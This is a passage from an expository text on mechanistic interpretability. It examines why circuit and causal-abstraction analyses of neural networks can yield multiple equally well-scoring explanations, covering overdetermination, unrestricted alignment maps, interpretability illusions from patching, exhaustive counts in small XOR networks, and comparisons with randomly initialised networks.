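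The search is even larger for circuits, because a circuit is a set of components. GPT-2 small has 10,296 possible pairs of heads and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible sets of heads. No one tests all of these sets, but every method of finding circuits selects from them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general point that, when several explanations fit equally well, a larger and more complex set of candidates makes a spurious discovery more likely. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain that predicted the emotional content of the photographs, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

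Statistical corrections for multiple searches and tests on new data can both reduce chance matches. If all 7.2 matches are due to chance, a second test on fresh prompts should leave only about 0.36 of them. The other three reasons are a bigger problem because the explanations they produce can pass the same test repeatedly.

### Several mechanisms that each suffice

Overdetermination is the presence of several causal pathways, each sufficient for the same behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates it with a very small system. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal components, $A$ and $B$, both copy it, and the output $Y$ is 1 if at least one of them is 1:

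$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \text{ or } B$$

An analyst who keeps $A$ and sets $B$ to zero gets the right output every time, so the circuit $\{A\}$ is perfectly faithful. So are $\{B\}$ and $\{A, B\}$. Asking for the smallest circuit eliminates $\{A, B\}$, the only complete description, and leaves $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$. These two are symmetric, so neither simplicity nor any other criterion that treats $A$ and $B$ alike can choose between them.

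Wang and colleagues designed their completeness criterion for such cases. If we remove $A$ from both the model and the circuit $\{A\}$, the model still answers correctly but the circuit is empty, so the criterion correctly shows that the circuit is incomplete. This works because $B$ is obviously the backup. In a large network, a redundant pathway may operate only in some contexts, and finding the interventions that reveal it is an open problem.

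Redundancy can also appear only after damage. McGrath and colleagues (2023) ablated components that had seemed important and found that the behaviour did not change, because other pathways compensated. They called this the "hydra effect", and it is also known as self-repair. In the small system above, $B$ is active all along, whereas in self-repair a component contributes little until another one is missing, much like the backup name movers in the IOI circuit.

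This makes ablation results ambiguous. If our analyst ablates the supposed negation head and nothing happens, the ablation alone doesn't show whether the head does nothing or something has replaced it. A large effect is well defined and measurable, but it doesn't show that this head is the only place where the network handles negation, since another pathway might do the same job.

Underspecification also leaves several explanations possible, but because there is too little evidence to choose between them, even if the network has only one mechanism. Suppose the analyst has tested a head only on sentences with "not". "Responds to negation" and "responds to the word 'not'" then fit the results equally well, but at most one can be the head's full description. In the overdetermined system, by contrast, both pathways are real, and an account that mentions only $A$ is wrong because it leaves out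 $B$.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* associates underspecification mainly with methods that predict something from activations, such as probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's internal state. It associates overdetermination mainly with causal methods such as ablation. It recommends restricting the admissible explanations when the problem is underspecification, and running more targeted interventions when it is overdetermination. This division is useful but not strict. For example, the analyst could settle the question about "not" with a single sentence containing "never", without restricting the admissible explanations.

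### Maps that can fit any algorithm

The searches discussed so far look for a part with a certain role, whereas a what-then-where search starts from an algorithm and uses an alignment map to find the algorithm's variables in the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) investigates what happens when this map can be as complicated as the analyst likes.

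The map, written $\phi$, has to be reversible. The analyst runs the network on a base prompt and a source prompt and applies $\phi$ to the hidden state from each run. Some coordinates of the result stand for the variable $V$. The analyst replaces these with the coordinates from the source prompt, then uses the inverse map to turn the mixture back into a hidden state:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{source}})_V,\; \phi(h_{\text{base}})_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

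The network then continues its computation from $h'$, and the IIA records how often the output is the one the algorithm predicts.

For IOI, Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm with a single internal variable, which records the order of the names. One of their prompts is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The second name is repeated, so the answer is the first name, Juana, and the order including the answer is ABBA. If the first name were repeated instead, the answer would be the second name and the order would be ABAB. Swapping in the variable's value from an ABAB prompt should therefore make the network answer "Kristi".

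Researchers train $\phi$ rather than design it by hand. They usually use distributed alignment search, which adjusts $\phi$ step by step until the swaps give the outputs that the algorithm predicts. The map is therefore trained to fit the analyst's hypothesis. Researchers measure IIA on swaps held out of training, which guards against the simplest kind of memorisation.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, with a sufficiently complex map, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task. Their theorem needs five assumptions:

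1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts.
2. Different inputs lead to different hidden states in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that makes the network give it.
4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
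5. The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds almost surely for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores numerical rounding. They also checked 1,280,000 inputs to a small trained network and found no two with the same hidden state. The third can fail, because some language models may be unable to output certain tokens, but earlier work suggests this is rare.

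The proof builds $\phi$ one layer at a time, and the result is essentially a giant lookup table. The main steps of the proof are easiest to follow in an example with two coordinates and two prompts.

Only countably many hidden states can arise from actual inputs, while there are uncountably many real numbers. So $\phi$ can assign each state a different number and put that number in every coordinate. For example, the Juana prompt could become (1, 1) and some ABAB prompt (2, 2). Any one coordinate then identifies the prompt, and therefore the value of every variable in the algorithm.

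One can work out what each swap should do from the resulting pair. For example, replacing the first coordinate of (1, 1) gives (2, 1). No prompt produces this pair, but it records where each part came from, which determines the algorithm's answer, "Kristi".

**We choose a state that gives that answer.** By the third assumption, some hidden state makes the network output "Kristi". Small changes to this state leave the answer unchanged, so uncountably many states give it, and some of them are still unused. We define $\phi^{-1}(2, 1)$ to be one of the unused states.

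Repeating this for every possible swap gives an IIA of 100%. All the reasoning about the order of the names went into constructing $\phi$. The network only had to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each answer.

Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. They prove that a perfect map exists, but not that training would find it or that a trained map would work on new inputs. The theorem's fifth assumption also restricts it to networks that solve the task, although they claim in the abstract that any network can be mapped to any algorithm. What happens with an untrained network therefore has to be settled by experiment.

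### Perfect scores in random networks

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used maps of increasing complexity. The simplest assigns variables directly to individual neurons. A linear map can first rotate or reflect the space of activations before assigning the variables. The most complex maps are reversible neural networks whose size the researchers can adjust.

They ran the IOI experiment on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest learn the task. With a non-linear map, IIA reached 100% in randomly initialised models of every size, although untrained models contain no learned IOI mechanism to discover. The algorithm also aligned with the trained versions of the two smaller models, which never learn the task, though their scores were lower than at random initialisation.

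A second experiment used a small network that receives four vectors and decides whether the statements "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value. One candidate algorithm computes the two equalities separately and then compares them. With linear maps, its IIA dropped substantially in the third layer, so an analyst might conclude that the network computes the separate equalities in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, IIA was near its maximum in all three layers, and this apparent evidence about location disappeared. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% even in an untrained version of the network.

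Flexible maps did not fit every algorithm. Another candidate for the same task copies the first vector and computes the rest in one step. Its IIA stayed around 50% whatever the map. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on only 1,000 examples, it matched over 99% of them, but with 1,280,000 it matched at most 55% of its training examples. They attribute this to the map's limited capacity. If the perfect map from the theorem exists here, it is too complicated for the maps they trained to represent.

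The IOI maps also had low IIA when the test prompts used names that had not appeared in training. The maps had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than a general way to read off their order. Testing on new names could reveal this problem, but an analyst who only holds out some of the swaps could report a score of 100% in good faith.

### Restricting the maps

The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. Rotating a space cannot produce a lookup table, so the construction in the proof no longer works. Some experimental evidence also supports this restriction. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer non-linear map had near-perfect IIA throughout training, even though the model only began to perform the task around step 3,000. The linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, as a measure of a learned mechanism should, and came close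 to perfect only at the end.

But the assumption that networks store information linearly may be false for the variable in question. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. An analyst who considers only simple linear encodings could miss such a variable, or conclude that the network does not use it. In some cases, linear maps also had a higher IIA than the network's accuracy on the task, which suggests that even these maps had partly learned to solve it. Sutter and colleagues say that their results incline them towards the linear view, but that they cannot formally justify this preference.

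Another reply is that trained models need simpler maps than random ones. In the Pythia model, maps with only one or two layers achieved perfect alignment later in training. Researchers could therefore report how complex a map must be for the algorithm to fit, and treat a fit with a simple map as stronger evidence. This seems sensible, but there is no principled way to weigh accuracy against complexity. Researchers had the same debate about probes several years earlier. They proposed limiting how much a probe can memorise, or measuring its complexity along with its accuracy, but never agreed on a solution.

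The problem is older than neural networks. Early philosophical accounts held that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping turns the system's states into the computation's states and the transitions correspond. Critics replied that, with a suitably contrived mapping, nearly any object would implement nearly any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, develop a stricter account, in which the correspondence must also hold when someone intervenes on the system:

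$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $L$ is the network and $H$ is the algorithm. The left side applies an intervention $i$ to the network, runs the network and translates the result with $\tau$. The right side translates the intervention with $\omega$, applies it to the algorithm and runs the algorithm. The two sides must agree for every intervention in the chosen set.

The lookup table from the theorem also meets this kind of condition, at least for swaps between real inputs, so the condition cannot be sufficient unless the mappings are limited. Geiger and colleagues treat which mappings to allow as a further question. They warn that lax constraints may permit too many claims about what a system represents, and they connect the issue to generalisation and prediction.

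One of their examples shows what a convincing mapping looks like. It is a small network for the same kind of equality task, and two of its hidden units compute:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1)$$

If $x_1 = x_2$, both units are zero; otherwise exactly one is positive. The algorithm's variable "$x_1$ equals $x_2$" therefore corresponds to whether the two units have the same value. A reader can check this correspondence by hand, and it holds for untested numbers, whereas the lookup table needs a separate entry for every case. So the theorem is a good argument against treating a high IIA from an unrestricted map as evidence of a mechanism, but a much weaker one against causal abstraction with a simple map that works on new inputs.

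### Patching a direction that the network does not use

Restricting maps to linear ones still leaves a narrower problem. Ordinary activation patching copies a component's whole activation. Researchers sometimes copy only the part that lies along one direction in the space of activations. If $v$ is a vector of length 1 pointing in that direction, the patched activation is:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big[v \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big]\, v$$

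They can find $v$ by optimisation, adjusting it until the patch has the desired effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues (2023) showed that this can produce an "interpretability illusion". In Sutter and colleagues' summary, the patch changes the model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway, without directly controlling the feature the analyst had in mind.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose one component outputs two numbers, $c$ and $d$. $c$ is 1 on prompts with "not" and −1 on prompts with "now", but nothing later in the network uses it. $d$ can influence the output, but it is 0 on every prompt, so this pathway is dormant. A different component outputs $e$, which is also 1 for "not" and −1 for "now". The model's preference for "closed" over "open" is $e + 2d$, so $e$ alone determines it on these prompts.

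The analyst is studying the first component and has fitted the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes $c$ and $d$ equally. The base prompt contains "now" and the source prompt contains "not".

| Run | $c$ | $d$ | $e$ | Preference for "closed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base prompt | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Source prompt | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base prompt, patched along $v$ | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Base prompt, whole component patched | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

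The component's activations on the two prompts differ by (2, 0). The part of this difference that lies along $v$ has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$ to the base activation of (−1, 0), giving (0, 1). Only the useless number $c$ distinguishes the two prompts, but because $v$ mixes $c$ and $d$, the patch also changes $d$ from 0 to 1. This activates the dormant pathway and raises the preference from −1 to 1, its value on the source prompt.

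This is a full recovery by the activation patching formula. The reverse swap works equally well, so IIA would be 100%. But the component has no influence on the answer on ordinary prompts. The optimiser finds $v$ because its objective depends only on changing the output, not on whether the network normally uses the pathway.

In the last row, copying the component's whole activation has no effect, while copying only part of it has the maximum effect. If the component really carried the information to the output, copying the whole activation should normally work too. Comparing the two effects is a useful check, though not a conclusive one, because in a real network one part of an activation might cancel another. A large discrepancy is still a good reason to look for a dormant pathway.

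Wu and colleagues (2024) disputed the conclusion. Sutter and colleagues report that Wu's group argued that the illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating a patch, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. Jørgensen and colleagues (2025) also make the point about definitions.

Whether $v$ counts as a cause in the invented example depends on the definition of a cause. Patching along $v$ changes the output as the hypothesis predicts, so $v$ qualifies if a cause is anything that changes the output when an analyst changes it. But $v$ does not explain how the network answers ordinary prompts, because on those prompts the signal travels through $e$ and the activation (0, 1) never occurs. A dormant pathway may be enough for someone who wants to steer a model. Circuit analysts, however, usually claim to have found how the model produces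 a behaviour, and the objection seems right that a successful patch along a fitted direction is not enough to support that claim.

### A formal definition of identifiability

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines identifiability formally, in terms of an interpretability task with three ingredients:

- $\mu$ is a probability distribution over queries. A query is a precise question about the network, such as what it outputs on certain prompts when head 9.9 is set to zero.
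- $\mathcal{E}$ is the class of explanations that the analyst is willing to consider, such as all possible circuits.
- $D$ is a measure of the error between the network's real answer to a query and the answer that an explanation gives.

If $q(M)$ is the real answer for the network $M$ on the inputs of interest, and $S_e(q)$ is the answer given by explanation $e$, then the average error of the explanation is:

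$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(M),\, S_e(q))\big]$$

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in $\mathcal{E}$ has the lowest $L_\mu$, apart from differences the analyst agreed in advance to ignore. IIA equals $1 - L_\mu$ when the queries are equally likely swaps, the explanations are ways of aligning an algorithm with the network, and the error is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one.

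The system with two copies of $X$ shows how the choice of queries matters. Let $p$ be the share of inputs with $X = 1$. The middle column below gives the error when the analyst queries only the system's output on ordinary inputs. The last column adds queries in which the analyst sets $A$ or $B$ to a chosen value.

| Circuit | Error on ordinary inputs | Error with interventions added |
|---|---|---|
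| Empty | $p$ | More than 0 |
| $\{A\}$ | 0 | More than 0 |
| $\{B\}$ | 0 | More than 0 |
| $\{A, B\}$ | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, the circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A, B\}$ fit equally well, so the task is not identifiable. Suppose we set $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0. The real system outputs 1, but the circuit $\{B\}$ does not include $A$ and predicts 0. Setting $B$ to 1 instead rules out $\{A\}$ in the same way, which leaves only $\{A, B\}$.

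When at least one explanation is perfect, dropping queries or enlarging the class $\mathcal{E}$ can add perfect explanations but cannot remove any. Adding queries can only reduce their number. An analyst who tests only "not" sentences uses too few queries, and one who allows arbitrary alignment maps uses too large a class. The 7.2 false matches among 144 heads are a different kind of error because they come from limited data. More data will expose them, but more answers to the same queries will never break a tie between $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$.

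When a task is non-identifiable, an honest report includes all the explanations that fit equally well, and exhaustive studies of small networks have found that there can be many. If an analyst reports only one, their expectations can determine which one. The formal definition does not prevent this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that a researcher can still choose the queries, the class of candidate explanations and the error measure so that a favoured explanation scores best. It recommends that researchers report these choices, so that readers can recognise a short list of candidates as an assumption rather than a finding.

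These results show that confirmation bias could occur but not that it did, because the false matches, the tied circuits and the perfect scores in random networks would appear even if the analyst had no favourite explanation.

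## Small networks in which every explanation can be counted

The ties in the previous section came from proofs and invented examples. Counting the explanations that fit a trained network requires trying them all, which is impossible when the network is a language model. Méloux and colleagues tried every explanation for networks of around ten neurons and counted those that got a perfect score on the field's tests.

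### A task that needs an intermediate step

XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. No single neuron can do this by adding up its inputs and applying a threshold, so a network needs an intermediate step, and several would work. An explanation has to name the intermediate logic gates (simple operations such as AND and OR) and the neurons that compute them.

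The first example is a standalone MLP with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It has (2 × 3) + (3 × 3) + (3 × 1) = 18 connections, so there are $2^{18}$ = 262,144 ways to keep some of them and delete the rest. A computer can test every one. The possible algorithms are also few enough to list. Méloux and colleagues found 56 ways to write XOR using AND, OR and negation in formulas up to three levels deep.

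### Four searches

For the where-then-what strategy, they first searched for circuits by running each part of the network on its own, with all other neurons and connections deleted, and keeping the parts that still computed XOR perfectly. The great majority failed, but 85 passed. One of these is the whole network, which trivially reproduces its own behaviour.

They then searched for interpretations of each circuit. Working from the inputs towards the output, the program gave each neuron a gate by dividing its activations into a range that means 0 and a range that means 1. The dividing line can often go in more than one place. If a neuron simply adds A and B, its activation is 0, 1, 1 or 2 in the four possible cases. A line between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate, and a line between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. The program followed both options into the next layer and dropped an option only if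 it left a later neuron with no consistent gate. This produced 45,543 complete interpretations, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

The what-then-where strategy starts with a search for algorithms, which here are the 56 formulas. The last search, for mappings, tries to assign one formula's intermediate gates to every possible set of neurons and keeps an assignment only if the IIA is 100%. Méloux and colleagues tried only two hand-picked formulas in this network. Both fitted perfectly, with a combined total of 159 perfect minimal mappings, not counting any mapping contained in a larger perfect one.

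These mappings only match gates to neurons and ranges of activation. Two algorithms fit here without something like the giant lookup table that the theorem on unrestricted alignment maps needed to make an algorithm fit.

### One network, two perfect algorithms

The two formulas were:

$$\text{"Not both":} \quad (A \text{ or } B) \text{ and not } (A \text{ and } B)$$

$$\text{"Two cases":} \quad (A \text{ and not } B) \text{ or } (B \text{ and not } A)$$

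An invented network that fits both is small enough to check by hand. It has three neurons in its first hidden layer and two in its second, and each outputs either 0 or 1:

- $p$ is 1 if at least one input is 1.
- $q$ is 1 unless both inputs are 1.
- $a$ copies A.
- $r$ is 1 if $p$, $q$ and $a$ are all 1.
- $s$ is 1 if $p$ and $q$ are 1 and $a$ is 0.

The output is 1 if $r$ or $s$ is 1.

| A | B | $p$ | $q$ | $a$ | $r$ | $s$ | Output |
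|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an analyst expects the "not both" formula and tests it on $p$ and $q$. They run the network on A = 0, B = 0 and replace $p$ with its value from A = 1, B = 0, which is 1. In the formula, "at least one" and "not both" are now true, so the output should be 1. In the network, $p$ and $q$ are 1 and $a$ is 0, so $s$ becomes 1 and the output is 1. The network's output also matches the formula's for every other swap, because exactly one of $r$ and $s$ is 1 when $p$ and $q$ are both 1, whatever $a$ is. Otherwise, $r$ and $s$ are both 0. The output therefore always equals "$p$ and $q$", and the IIA is 100%.

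Another analyst expects the "two cases" formula and tests it on $r$ and $s$. The output always equals "$r$ or $s$", so this analyst also gets an IIA of 100%.

Both analysts ran a proper causal test and reported the result correctly, but a perfect score for the favoured algorithm does not rule out a perfect score for its rival. Méloux and colleagues' program counted every explanation that passed, without favouring any, so their counts are evidence of non-identifiability rather than bias.

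Another experiment on the invented network shows how the formulas are related. If an analyst changes $p$ but holds $r$ and $s$ fixed, the output stays the same, so $p$ and $q$ affect the output only through $r$ and $s$. The network first computes the parts of the "not both" formula, then uses them to compute the parts of the "two cases" formula. A complete description includes both steps, and each analyst has found only one of them.

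Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. The two formulas are incompatible by that definition, although here they describe two stages of one computation. Some of the 45,543 interpretations and 159 mappings may likewise be parts or variants of one larger account, so the totals probably overstate how many explanations actually conflict. They are still a fair count of the different explanations an analyst could publish with a perfect score.

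### Bigger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on many networks trained to compute different logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping. The circuit counts are too low because the larger search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network.

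A follow-up study, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, also found that wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits.

Training a network on more tasks had the opposite effect. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly up to four gates and did not change significantly after that. The number probably fell because a network that computes more gates has fewer spare neurons. Language models perform a huge number of tasks, which might reduce the number of explanations for each, but they are also vastly bigger. The experiments varied size and number of tasks separately, so we can't tell from them which effect would be stronger in a language model.

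Poor training doesn't seem to be the main cause either. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the number of circuits but increased the total number of interpretations, and it had no significant effect on the mappings.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It takes 784 pixel values and passes them through two layers of 128 neurons, then three layers of three neurons and a single output. In the narrow final part alone, they found 3,209 valid circuits. They argue that if the earlier part contains any valid circuit, the full network must have at least 3,209, because each of the final circuits can complete it. That condition is easy to meet, since the entire earlier part counts as a circuit. But all these alternatives lie in the last ten neurons, a part the researchers kept narrow so that they could search it. The result shows that a network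 trained on realistic images can still have many valid circuits, but it provides little evidence about the wide layers.

### Partial counts in language models

These are toy networks, and language models may be different. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but reply that anyone who believes language models are different must show why the problem would disappear at a larger scale. This is a good answer to someone who assumes that a circuit is unique, but it is not evidence that language models have many explanations. Finding that evidence requires studying language models.

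A language model has too many possible circuits to test them all, but it is possible to test every combination of a few components. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this with groups of 12 neurons in three models of one to two billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as one about the Eiffel Tower with the intermediate step "France" and the answer "Paris". Copying the 12 neurons' activations from a question about the first step alone often made the model prefer "France". Yavuz then tested all $2^{12}$ = 4,096 subsets of each group.

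The full group changed the answer in 28 cases across the three models. In 17 of them, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. So two analysts could report completely different sets of neurons as responsible, with equally good results.

These alternatives differ less than two rival algorithms would, though, because Yavuz found that the neurons' effects roughly add up. Suppose a model favours "Paris" by 3 logits and each of the 12 neurons can reduce that lead by 0.7. Any five of them will then change the answer, and it is easy to find two sets of five that don't overlap. Both sets would be parts of one mechanism made of many small contributions. This also fits Yavuz's observation that separate subsets were common when the model's lead was small (13 of 15 cases) and uncommon when it was large (4 of 13). That pattern is tentative, because Yavuz chose the dividing line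 between small and large after seeing some of the results.

### Choosing the simplest explanation

Méloux and colleagues doubt that taking the simplest of the many explanations that fit would solve the problem. They question whether an analyst should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node, and report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments. In the follow-up study, training methods that push a network to use fewer connections correlated only weakly with uniqueness.

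How simple a formula is depends on what one counts. Written with AND, OR and NOT, the "not both" formula needs four operations and the "two cases" formula needs five. If "and not" counts as a single gate, both need three. Both also use two neurons in the invented network. An analyst who prefers one formula can easily find a measure that favours it, or at least ranks the two equally.

The best evidence for choosing the smallest circuit comes from He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. They used the IOI task to study the 14 most influential attention heads in each of six models: GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that differed from one another only in their training seed. For each of the 16,384 subsets of these heads, they replaced the heads' outputs at the last token with those from a prompt that repeats the other name. A subset was sufficient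 if the model then switched to the other answer more than 90% of the time. Every model had a unique smallest sufficient subset, with three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the others. In those five models, no other pair among all 144 heads was sufficient.

So the smallest circuit can be unique in a real language model, despite what Méloux and colleagues' results might suggest. But its size depends on the threshold. When He and colleagues raised it to 95%, some of the five similar models needed three heads instead of two.

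The smallest sufficient set is also a very incomplete explanation. Three heads are enough to switch the answer at the last token because they use the output of earlier heads in Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit. Preferring simpler explanations helps remove parts that have no effect, but simplicity is a poor reason to believe that a network lacks a mechanism.

### When several explanations may be good enough

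Méloux and colleagues consider it reasonable for someone with practical aims to accept an explanation that is not unique, as long as it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. But they say this non-identifiability is a problem if the aim is understanding. They compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms and make identical predictions.

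The comparison overstates the evidence that such circuits are equivalent. The two formulations of mechanics agree on every experiment, whereas two circuits with perfect scores have only been shown to agree on the inputs and interventions that someone tried. The "not both" and "two cases" formulas each passed every test that swapped their own variables, but someone who knew only the "not both" formula would wrongly expect changing $p$ to affect the output even with $r$ and $s$ held fixed.

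A better defence is that explanations can differ because they describe a network at different levels of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that an interpretation only makes sense relative to a fixed level, and that we must accept some non-identifiability to compare interpretations at all. This is persuasive for the invented network, where the formulas describe different stages, but it doesn't help when two explanations at the same level place the same gate in different neurons. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, which would force each analyst in the XOR example to discover the other's neurons.

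Researchers can measure whether alternative circuits are interchangeable in practice, and the results so far conflict. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that involves copying a sequence of tokens. The circuits differed in structure depending on how common the tokens were, but connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. For predicting the model's answers on this task, it would matter little which circuit an analyst reported.

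Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found the opposite when comparing circuits for the IOI task in GPT-2 small that were obtained with different but defensible settings. Two circuits agreed on whether they got a prompt right about 60% of the time, but almost all of that agreement was chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. Many of the small circuits could barely do the task, which makes them weak competing explanations. But kappa stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size, including sizes at which the circuits were about 95% accurate, so even the accurate circuits made their mistakes on different prompts.

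The two studies used different tasks, models and ways of varying the circuits, so neither refutes the other. They show that calling several circuits "equally good" requires comparing them prompt by prompt, which an analyst who stopped at the first circuit that fitted cannot do.

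## Published circuits compared with random circuits and random networks

A circuit's score means little unless it is compared with the score of a null model, which is a network or circuit known to lack the claimed mechanism and analysed in the same way. If the null model scores just as well, even a high score is not evidence of the mechanism.

The dead salmon that Bennett and colleagues scanned in 2009 was a null model for brain imaging. A dead brain cannot respond to photographs, so every region the analysis picked out was a false positive. In a living volunteer, the same result would have looked like a discovery, and researchers who expected activity there would have had little reason to check the statistics.

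### A random network that predicts sentiment

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with BERT, an older language model, with all its weights set at random. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then checked whether any of the main directions in which each layer's activations varied correlated with the labels. Some correlations had a p-value below 0.05, meaning that correlations at least as strong would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real relationship. The researchers deliberately made no correction for the number of tests, and they do not expect these correlations to remain significant after one.

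A probe trained on the same activations also predicted the labels better than chance. This result is harder to dismiss because random layers scramble a sentence without erasing which words it contains. A review containing "terrible" still produces different activations from one containing "wonderful", and a probe can learn the difference.

In a fuller test on 1,000 sentences, the researchers compared the trained BERT with 100 random versions of it. Every trained layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random networks. High probe accuracy can therefore come almost entirely from the input, and a comparison with random guessing does not reveal this.

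Comparison with a random network can also support a claim. The researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. For comparison, they randomised the model's layers but kept its trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers lowered this to about 38% by the end of the network, whereas the trained layers raised it slightly. In the final layers, the gap between the trained and random networks was far larger than chance would produce.

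### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier's output. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of image classifiers and found that the maps could still look plausible.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied it to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

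$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Most of the strengths $z_j$ are zero on any given input. Each direction $d_j$ with its strength is called a latent, and researchers hope it stands for one concept. Circuit researchers sometimes use latents as components in place of heads. There are far too many latents to label by hand, so a language model reads the texts that activate a latent most and writes a description. The model then tries to use the description to tell correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

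Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. The interpretability scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the random networks scored lower in the smallest. As a control, they gave a trained network a new random vector each time a token appeared, even if the token was repeated, and the scores fell to near chance.

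Latents in the random networks mostly responded to one token or a handful, which may explain their scores. "Responds to the word 'door'" is a correct and easily verified description of such a latent, but it describes the vocabulary rather than anything the network learned. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average score fails to show that sparse autoencoders learn more from a trained network, not that they learn nothing more.

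One can also keep the trained network and randomise the tool. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed or restricted parts of the autoencoder at random values. These versions nearly matched fully trained ones on the accuracy of descriptions (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing the model's output (0.73 against 0.72). One of the versions is a rather generous null, though. It let each direction move until its cosine similarity with its random starting point fell to 0.8, and a vector at that limit has the form

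$$d = 0.8\,d_{\text{start}} + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to the start. That leaves plenty of room to learn.

Other measures do separate trained from random networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for 175 features in single dimensions of three language models and applied the same search to random versions of them. It found none in two of the random models and 11 in the third. Researchers therefore need to run the comparison to learn whether a particular method separates the two. All these results, like the perfect IIA scores in random language models, concern how permissive a measure is. No analyst's preference was involved, but an analyst hoping for meaningful latents could have found well-described ones in a network that had learned nothing.

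### Six circuits and three strict tests

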